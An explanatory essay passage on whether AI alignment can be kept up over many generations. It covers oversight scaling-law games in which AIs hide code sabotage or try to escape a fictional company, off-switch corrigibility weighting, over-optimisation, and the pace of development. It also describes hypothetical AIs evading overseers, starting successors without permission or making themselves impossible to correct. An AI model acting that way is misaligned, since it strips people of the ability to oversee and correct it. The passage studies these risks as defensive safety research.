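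A judge that checks outputs one at a time can also miss harm caused by a series of them. Fifty payments may each look reasonable but together empty someone's account. Melo and colleagues acknowledge that approval of each output doesn't carry over to an agent that acts in a loop. Alignment differs from halting in this way, because a combination of aligned parts may not be aligned, as the simulated consultancies showed.

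Another difficulty is that the standard output has to be acceptable in every situation. A chatbot can decline to answer, but a car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour may have no action that is always safe. And a judge that never changes would apply its original values forever, as the imaginary Bostonian AI did with the values of 1700.

Verified construction therefore works for properties that people can state exactly and that still hold when parts are combined. Memory limits, forbidden commands and a working off switch are more promising candidates than "acts in people's interests". Forced halting also gives people repeated chances to examine an AI and decide whether to continue, because somebody has to restart it each time it stops. People would have to keep that decision for themselves, since an AI that could start its own successor would bypass them.

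### What a proof of real impossibility would need

Some physicists designing the first atomic bomb wondered whether its heat could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing more heat and igniting the whole atmosphere. They calculated that air that hot would lose energy as radiation faster than fusion could supply it, so the reaction would die out. If they had found that the reaction would sustain itself, they would have had a strong reason not to test the bomb.

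People who think lasting alignment is impossible would need a result about actual AI systems. Before the first atomic bomb test, the comparable result would have been a calculation showing that the bomb would ignite the Earth's atmosphere. A theorem that no general procedure can tell whether an arbitrary explosive will ignite an arbitrary gas might well have been true, but it would not have helped anyone decide whether to go ahead with the test.

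An impossibility proof about AI would first have to define alignment in a way that people recognise as what they want. If the definition required perfect behaviour in every conceivable situation, no person would meet it either, and failing to meet it might be harmless. The proof would also have to cover the highly capable AIs that developers could build, including any designed to be easy to check. We can conclude too little about these AIs from a result about all programs, and a result about today's neural networks might not apply to later designs.

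A proof would then have to show that these AIs diverge from their target, not just that nobody can certify them as aligned. For AIs that start out aligned, that means comparing two rates, as the physicists did. One is how fast errors in the AIs' aims appear and grow, and the other is how fast, at best, people and other AIs could find and correct them. Petillo's formula for control has roughly this form, but nobody has measured its exponents. The proof would have to establish that errors outpace every feasible method of correction, which is much harder than finding one method that fails.

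The physicists could test their assumptions about radiation and fusion in a laboratory. A proof that alignment can't last would likewise need assumptions about how AIs change that other researchers could test, at least on weaker systems. The proof wouldn't have to apply forever to be useful. If it showed that a particular kind of AI would almost certainly turn against people within a hundred generations, whatever anyone did to correct it, that would be reason enough not to build that kind of AI.

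## Limits on complexity and scale that could prevent divergence

If an AI diverges only when errors in its aims build up faster than they are corrected, people could keep it aligned by slowing the build-up. They might limit how much more capable the AI is than its overseers, how complicated its target is, how hard it optimises, how many fields it works in, how often it has failures that can't be repaired, or how fast it changes. Each limit reduces its capability somewhat, and an AI restricted enough might no longer be highly capable.

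### The gap between an AI and its overseers

In 1956 the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics, published what he called the law of requisite variety. Suppose that an AI's plans can go wrong in nine ways and its overseer has three possible corrections. Suppose also that any one correction turns different faults into different results. The overseer can then reduce the nine results to three at best, because

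number of results ≥ number of faults / number of corrections

She would need nine corrections to get the one good result every time. Ashby summed this up as "only variety can destroy variety", which seems to mean that a simple overseer can't control a complicated AI.

But the law holds only if a correction has different results for different faults. An off switch has the same result whatever the AI was planning, so an overseer with a working switch needs only two responses, to let the AI run or to stop it. To choose between them, she still has to tell harmful plans from useful ones, which gets harder as the AI's abilities move further beyond hers.

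Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how much harder oversight becomes when the AI is more capable than its overseers. They had language models play four games in which one side tried to get away with something and the other tried to stop it. They measured the models' general ability by their ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between models' answers. The ratings work like those in chess, where a player rated 400 points below an opponent wins about one game in eleven. The table shows their estimates of how often overseers would succeed against an AI rated 400 points higher.

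| Game | The overseer's job | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Work out which player is secretly killing the others | 13.5% |
| Debate | Pick the right answer after two AIs have argued about it | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot sabotage hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% |

A judge who tossed a coin would be right in half of the debates, so 51.7% is barely better than guessing.

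These estimates already allow for intermediate overseers. A trusted AI might oversee a slightly more capable one, which could then oversee the next, and so on up to the most capable. Every step has to succeed. Whether small steps help depends on whether the overseer has a head start, meaning that an AI is better at catching misconduct than an equally able AI is at getting away with it. Applying their formula to a total gap of 1,000 points gives these chances of success:

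| Overseer's head start | One step | Two steps | Five steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.08% |
| 600 points | 9% | 41% | 62% |

An overseer with no head start is the weaker player at every step, so adding steps mostly gives it more chances to lose. If it has a large head start, smaller steps replace one game it would likely lose with several it would likely win. In games that strongly favour the overseer, the best step size approaches 400/ln 10, or about 174 Elo points, which is the closest anyone has come to a numerical limit on the capability gap.

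Developers have some influence over the head start. In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, greater general ability helped the overseers more than their opponents. In Backdoor Code it helped the saboteurs more, mainly because they wrote more sabotage that worked, not because they hid it better. A developer could shift the advantage in that game back toward the overseers by accepting only short, simple programs, but this would rule out some useful ones.

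Even 62% is far too low for safety. Engels and colleagues compare oversight with American aviation, where the standard is fewer than one fatality per 100,000 flight hours. Their games are also simplified, and the models, from 2025 or earlier, misbehaved because the researchers told them to. An AI that acts out an escape in a story might be better or worse at a real one.

The gap between current models and their overseers is hard to judge, because companies publish little about how they check their models' work. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading company using oversight methods of this kind in production. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests tracking an "oversight gap", the difference between the oversight that AI research needs and the oversight it gets. A company could have enough experts and tools to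 check everything and still have a large gap, because checking costs money and slows the work.

### How much the AI has to agree with people about

An overseer also needs to know what she is checking for, and the longer the list, the more work it takes to agree on it. Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, proves a minimum for that work. Aran Nayebi, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, imagines *N* agents, some human and some artificial, with *M* objectives such as honesty and privacy. Each agent estimates how well a situation scores on each objective. They exchange messages until every pair's estimates differ by no more than ε, with high probability. In the worst case, the number of bits they have to exchange is at least proportional to

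*M* × *N*² × log(1/ε)

Doubling the number of objectives doubles the minimum, and doubling the number of agents quadruples it. Requiring more precision raises the minimum much less, since reducing the permitted disagreement from 1% to 0.01% only doubles it.

Computers could handle this much communication far more easily than people could. With 1,000 objectives and 1,000 agents, *M* × *N*² is a billion. A computer can send a billion bits, or 125 megabytes, in seconds. If a thousand people shared the work equally by answering yes-or-no questions, each would have to answer a million.

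Nayebi proves that for a broad class of methods in which no single message changes anyone's mind very much, the minimum amount of communication also grows with the number of possible situations multiplied by how far apart the agents' beliefs were at the start. Forty yes-or-no facts about a patient allow more than a trillion situations. A model that has learned from human writing probably starts with beliefs fairly close to people's, which would reduce the communication needed, but nobody has measured by how much.

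Like the impossibility proofs, these results describe the worst case. They also measure only agreement, and an AI could agree with people about exactly which actions are harmful without caring whether it did harm. The results are best read as a warning against targets such as "all human values". Nayebi recommends a small set of values that people can agree on, and careful checks on the situations where mistakes would be most dangerous.

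He proposes such a set in a companion paper. Its aim is corrigibility, and Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives an agent five goals in order of priority:

1. Wait for a person's permission before acting.
2. Keep the off switch working.
3. Say only what is true.
4. Avoid effects that close off future options.
5. Do the task.

Each goal has a numerical weight, chosen so that the agent never gains by sacrificing a safety goal for the task. Suppose the weights are 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1. An agent that disables the switch and acts without permission scores −1 on the first goal instead of +1, and so loses 20 points. It could gain at most 12 + 5 + 2 = 19 points on truthfulness, side effects and the task, and nothing on the second goal. It therefore waits for permission, however valuable the task is. Nayebi proves this for a single decision, and proves a weaker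 guarantee for agents that make many decisions and create other agents.

The list stays at five items however many values people have, so it avoids the difficulty of adding objectives, but not the problem of too many situations. An agent has to learn these goals, and it will learn them slightly wrong. Nayebi shows that the chance of a violation in a single decision grows only in proportion to the error, but here the error is the largest one in any possible situation, which testers can't find by trying only some situations. His result for many decisions uses an average error, which testers can estimate, though only for situations like those they tried.

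A corrigible agent can also do great harm if its overseer lets it. Nayebi proves that an agent can be corrigible without benefiting people, and vice versa. To show that his agent would benefit people on average, he assumes that the overseer stops it whenever she expects its action to be worse than stopping. If she can't understand the plan, her expectations may be badly wrong, so a simple target doesn't remove the need to limit the capability gap.

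Developers don't train today's leading models this way. They usually combine safety and usefulness into one score, which lets a model trade one for the other. Nayebi's ordering would prevent that, but an agent that waited for permission before every action could work only as fast as people could approve its plans. People could approve a hundred actions at once, but then they would check each one less carefully.

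### How hard the AI optimises

Even a short list of goals can be dangerous if an AI pursues a flawed version of it too hard. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that the version an AI pursues will always be flawed. Developers can't write down everything they want, so the objective they train for is only an approximation. The model falls short of even that objective because its size is limited, its training data are finite, and training stops before finding the best settings.

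Small flaws in the measure used to score plans need not matter, because the outcome depends on how its largest errors compare with the largest real benefits. The plans with the best scores will usually be good if huge errors are rarer than huge benefits, but if huge errors are more common, those plans will mostly score well because of an error.

Suppose an AI writes a number of plans, scores them all and carries out the highest-scoring one. An ordinary plan is worth between 0 and 10, with every value equally likely, and its score is accurate. One plan in a thousand has a hidden flaw that adds 100 to its score and makes its real value −50.

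| Plans compared | Chance that the AI picks a flawed plan | Average real value of its choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 4.9 |
| 10 | 1% | 8.5 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 4.2 |
| 1,000 | 63% | −28 |

An AI gets much better results by comparing ten plans than by taking the first one, but comparing a thousand leads to disaster, even though the AI and its scoring stay the same.

Anyone who knew these numbers would tell the AI to stop at about a dozen plans. Maier and colleagues argue that developers of general-purpose AI can't know them, because that would require a formula for what people really want. Developers therefore can't find the breaking point in advance, so they should limit optimisation well before they might reach it. They could stop training early or restrict the model's size. *Take Goodhart Seriously* doesn't suggest how early or how small, and its reasoning implies that nobody could calculate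 a safe figure.

This may be too pessimistic. The mathematical results behind it cover particular families of probability distributions, and the claim that general-purpose AI falls on the harmful side is an unproven judgement. People can also notice some errors without a formula. In the example, they could throw out every plan that scores above 10, because no honest plan can score that high. This check requires knowing roughly how good an honest plan can be, as a bank does when a trader reports impossible profits, so it works less well for an AI whose honest plans are better than anything people have seen.

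Developers already limit optimisation to some extent. In the later stages of training, they usually penalise the model for moving too far from its earlier version. But they choose the size of the penalty to get a good product, and nobody has shown that a penalty of the same size would keep a much more capable AI safe.

Limiting how many options an AI tries reduces its capability more when good solutions are rare. An AI that draws up school timetables could stop after a dozen attempts and lose very little. An AI looking for a new antibiotic might have to consider a million molecules to find one that works, and a search that large would also turn up molecules that score well only because the scoring is flawed.

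### How many fields the AI works in

Developers can more safely let an AI search harder in a field where they understand what can go wrong, which is a reason to limit each AI to one field.

The engineer Ali Minai thinks that limiting an AI's complexity to keep it aligned would make it useless. In *Bounded Alignment*, Minai (2025) argues that people want AI to be autonomous, creative, versatile and able to keep learning, and that the same qualities would allow it to deceive and disobey them. He believes even a robot waiter would need all of these qualities to do its job. He therefore argues that people should give up on perfect alignment and settle for an AI whose behaviour is "almost always acceptable" to almost everyone it affects, which is roughly what they expect of one another.

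His proposal limits what people demand of the AI, not what the AI may do. How reassuring it is depends on how "almost" is defined. An AI that takes a million actions a day and acts acceptably 99.9% of the time will still take a thousand unacceptable actions a day. That might be tolerable for an AI that serves food, but not for one that runs a power grid.

Minai also assumes too quickly that useful AI has to be general. A robot waiter has to cope with spilled soup and crying children, but it doesn't have to design vaccines. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins far better than any person could by hand, and it has no plans of its own. AIs like these can be very useful, but they don't outperform people at most intellectual work.

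A narrow field also makes guarantees more practical. In 2024, David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and other researchers proposed an approach called guaranteed safe AI. It combines a model of how the AI's actions affect the world, a precise statement of which effects are acceptable, and a program that checks the AI's plans against both. For an AI that controls a reservoir, engineers could model rainfall and the flow of water, state that the water must never reach the top of the dam, and check every plan for opening the gates. The guarantee would depend on the model's accuracy, so it could fail in a storm that the model treated as impossible.

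Each part becomes harder to build as the AI's field gets wider. Nobody knows how to build the model or the statement for an AI that advises a government on everything. The model would have to include how millions of people respond to taxes, wars and rumours, and the statement would have to define a good society.

People could measure an AI's breadth by listing the kinds of work it can do well and the systems it has permission to change. The leading models would exceed any strict limit on kinds of work, since companies build them to be good at nearly everything. Permissions are easier to restrict. A company could give a general model access to one reservoir and nothing else, although the model would still know how to do other things if it escaped that restriction. A company could also create something close to a general AI by connecting fifty narrow systems and letting them pass work to one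 another.

### How often alignment fails beyond repair

None of these limits would prevent every failure, so whether alignment lasts depends on how the remaining risk changes over time. Suppose that alignment fails beyond repair in generation *n* with probability *p*ₙ, independently of other generations. The chance that it survives forever is

(1 − *p*₁) × (1 − *p*₂) × (1 − *p*₃) × …

As long as no single failure is certain, the chance of never failing is above zero exactly when the sum of the failure probabilities, *p*₁ + *p*₂ + *p*₃ + …, is finite.

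To see why, first suppose the total is infinite. Since 1 − *p* is never more than e^(−*p*), the chance of surviving *n* generations is at most e^(−(*p*₁ + … + *p*ₙ)), which shrinks to zero as the sum grows without limit.

Now suppose the total is finite. Then after some generation, the later probabilities add up to less than a half. The chance of any later failure is at most that sum, so the chance of surviving from then on is more than a half. The chance of getting that far is a product of finitely many positive numbers, so it is also positive.

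| Chance of failure in generation *n* | Survives 1,000 generations | Survives a million | Survives forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.001 | 37% | practically 0 | 0 |
| 0.001/*n* | 99.3% | 98.6% | 0 |
| 0.001, then half as much each time | 99.8% | 99.8% | 99.8% |

The probabilities in the middle row have an infinite sum, so alignment is certain to fail eventually, but the chance of survival doesn't fall to a half until about generation 10³⁰⁰. For any purpose people care about, this is nearly as good as the bottom row. We could therefore prove that divergence is certain without knowing whether it would happen next year or long after the stars have gone out.

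Successive generations may not fail independently, either. Suppose researchers think it equally likely that their method never fails and that it has a 0.002 chance of failing in every generation. Their estimate of the risk for the next generation is 0.001, as in the top row, but the chance that alignment survives forever is 50%. A steady risk estimate may therefore reflect uncertainty about the method rather than a separate risk in each generation.

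Testing can't establish figures this low any time soon. To be 95% confident that the chance of failure per generation is below 0.001, we would need about 3,000 generations in a row without a failure. The risk may also rise, because Engels and colleagues found that the estimated success of oversight generally falls as the overseen AI gets stronger. For the risk to keep shrinking, oversight would have to improve faster than the AI does.

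Repair makes the requirement much easier to meet. Suppose that at each step an aligned AI has a 0.001 chance of becoming misaligned, and that people have a 0.05 chance of repairing a misaligned one. Let *A* be the share of the time that the AI is aligned. In the long run, it must become misaligned as often as people repair it, so

*A* × 0.001 = (1 − *A*) × 0.05

*A* = 0.05/0.051 ≈ 98%

The AI keeps failing forever, yet it is aligned about 98% of the time, and an average failure lasts 20 steps.

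The calculation assumes that people can still repair the AI after it has become misaligned. A highly capable AI could do a lot in 20 steps, including making itself impossible to correct. If one failure in a hundred ended that way, there would be an even chance of such a failure within about 70,000 steps, or within about 7,000 if it were one in ten. Only the probabilities of these permanent failures need to have a finite sum, so people could tolerate frequent small failures if they were sure they could undo them.

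Keeping the use of an AI reversible costs money. A hospital that can't treat patients without its AI can't practically switch it off, even if the off switch works. To be able to switch it off, the hospital would have to keep training doctors to work without the AI and pay them to practise.

### How fast the AI changes

To interpret a chance of failure per generation, we need to know how long a generation lasts. Engels and colleagues suggest measuring a "control half-life", the time it takes for the chance of still being in control to fall to 50%. At a constant risk of 0.001 per generation, the half-life is 693 generations, which would take 58 years at one generation a month but less than two years at one a day.

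Faster change also leaves people less time to repair failures. Suppose each step in the last example is a week, so people need 20 weeks on average to repair a failure. If the AI went through ten generations a week and people worked no faster, it would be aligned 83% of the time instead of 98%. At a hundred generations a week, it would be aligned 33% of the time.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has come to think AI is changing too fast. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that progress has sped up drastically since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI increasingly helps build the next generation. The July attack on Hugging Face also worried him. He thinks that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents might be able to take over computers across the whole internet.

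He proposes that each leading company give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, that companies in democracies agree on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, and that democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. He doesn't want companies to stop training models. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them, whereas researchers can learn a lot from today's models. He believes they could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gave them even an extra year or two.

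In November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing laws that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He still calls stopping "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build the most powerful AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he thinks that people can build it safely. Delay also harms people such as his father, who died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

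The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks Anthropic is offering to slow down too little. He had earlier compared its CEO, Dario Amodei, to a man driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, who offers to slow down to 50 when he ought to stop. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) says 85 would have been a more accurate figure than 50. He quotes Anthropic's first commitment, which is to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models.

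A two-week wait between generations would do little at today's speeds, but it would matter more if AI development got much faster. It would stretch a two-month generation from 60 days to 74, an increase of less than a quarter, but a one-day generation would take 15 days. If each model needed help from the last one, there could be no more than about 26 generations a year. Häggström worries that AI could reach a critical level after only six more generations. In that case, the waits would add only 84 days in total, and each might be too short to find a flaw that takes months to detect.

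In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, agrees with Amodei's direction but wants companies to pause AI research and development as soon as possible. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slower progress, even if AI helps with the safety research. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks success probably requires an international agreement. If China refused one and seemed determined to race, he would have American companies resume the work as slowly as they could without losing the race.

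Much of the dispute is therefore about how long it takes to learn to align a superintelligence. Amodei hopes that a year or two would make a large difference, and Lifland doesn't think researchers are that close, but neither can point to a measurement. If Lifland is right, pacing within one country would not give researchers enough time to finish the work.

Slowing down also can't make alignment permanent by itself. If the risk stays at 0.001 per generation, having fewer generations a year postpones the failure without preventing it. To prevent it, people would have to use the extra time to lower the risk of each generation or improve repair. Permanently stopping new generations would make the sum finite, because nothing more would be added to it. Even then, the existing AIs could diverge as the world and people's values changed around them, as the imaginary Bostonian AI would have done after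 1700.

### Whether a limited AI would still be highly capable

A strict limit on breadth rules out a highly capable AI by definition, because an AI that works in only one field can't outperform people at most intellectual work. The other limits are less restrictive. An AI that gives keeping its off switch working priority over its task can still excel at the task. One that compares a dozen plans instead of a thousand can still outperform people who think of only two. Pacing delays new abilities but doesn't rule them out.

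The limit on the capability gap is harder to classify, because the gap depends on who is overseeing the AI. If a chain of trusted AIs helped people check everything the most capable AI did, that AI would no longer count as highly capable compared with its overseers, even though it might still design medicines that no unaided person could understand. People would really be overseeing it only if every link in the chain worked, and the best chain in the 1,000-point example worked 62% of the time.

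Combining the limits would reduce what an AI can do more than any one of them alone. For example, an AI that designs medicines might search only as far as its developers trust its scoring, send each design through a chain of overseers, and wait for a person's permission before ordering a test. Its developers might replace it once a year, after checking its successor. The AI could probably still find drugs that people would have missed. But it would find them much more slowly than the same AI without the limits, and it would miss the ones that only a very long search could reach.

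The limits also support one another, so each might not need to be as tight as it would alone. Slower change gives overseers time to build better tools, which narrows the gap. A narrower field makes scoring errors easier to find, so the AI can safely search harder. A dependable off switch lets people repair failures that would otherwise be permanent. Nobody has tested how much capability an AI would keep under these combined limits, but developers could start by adding them to present models one at a time and measuring how much useful work is lost.
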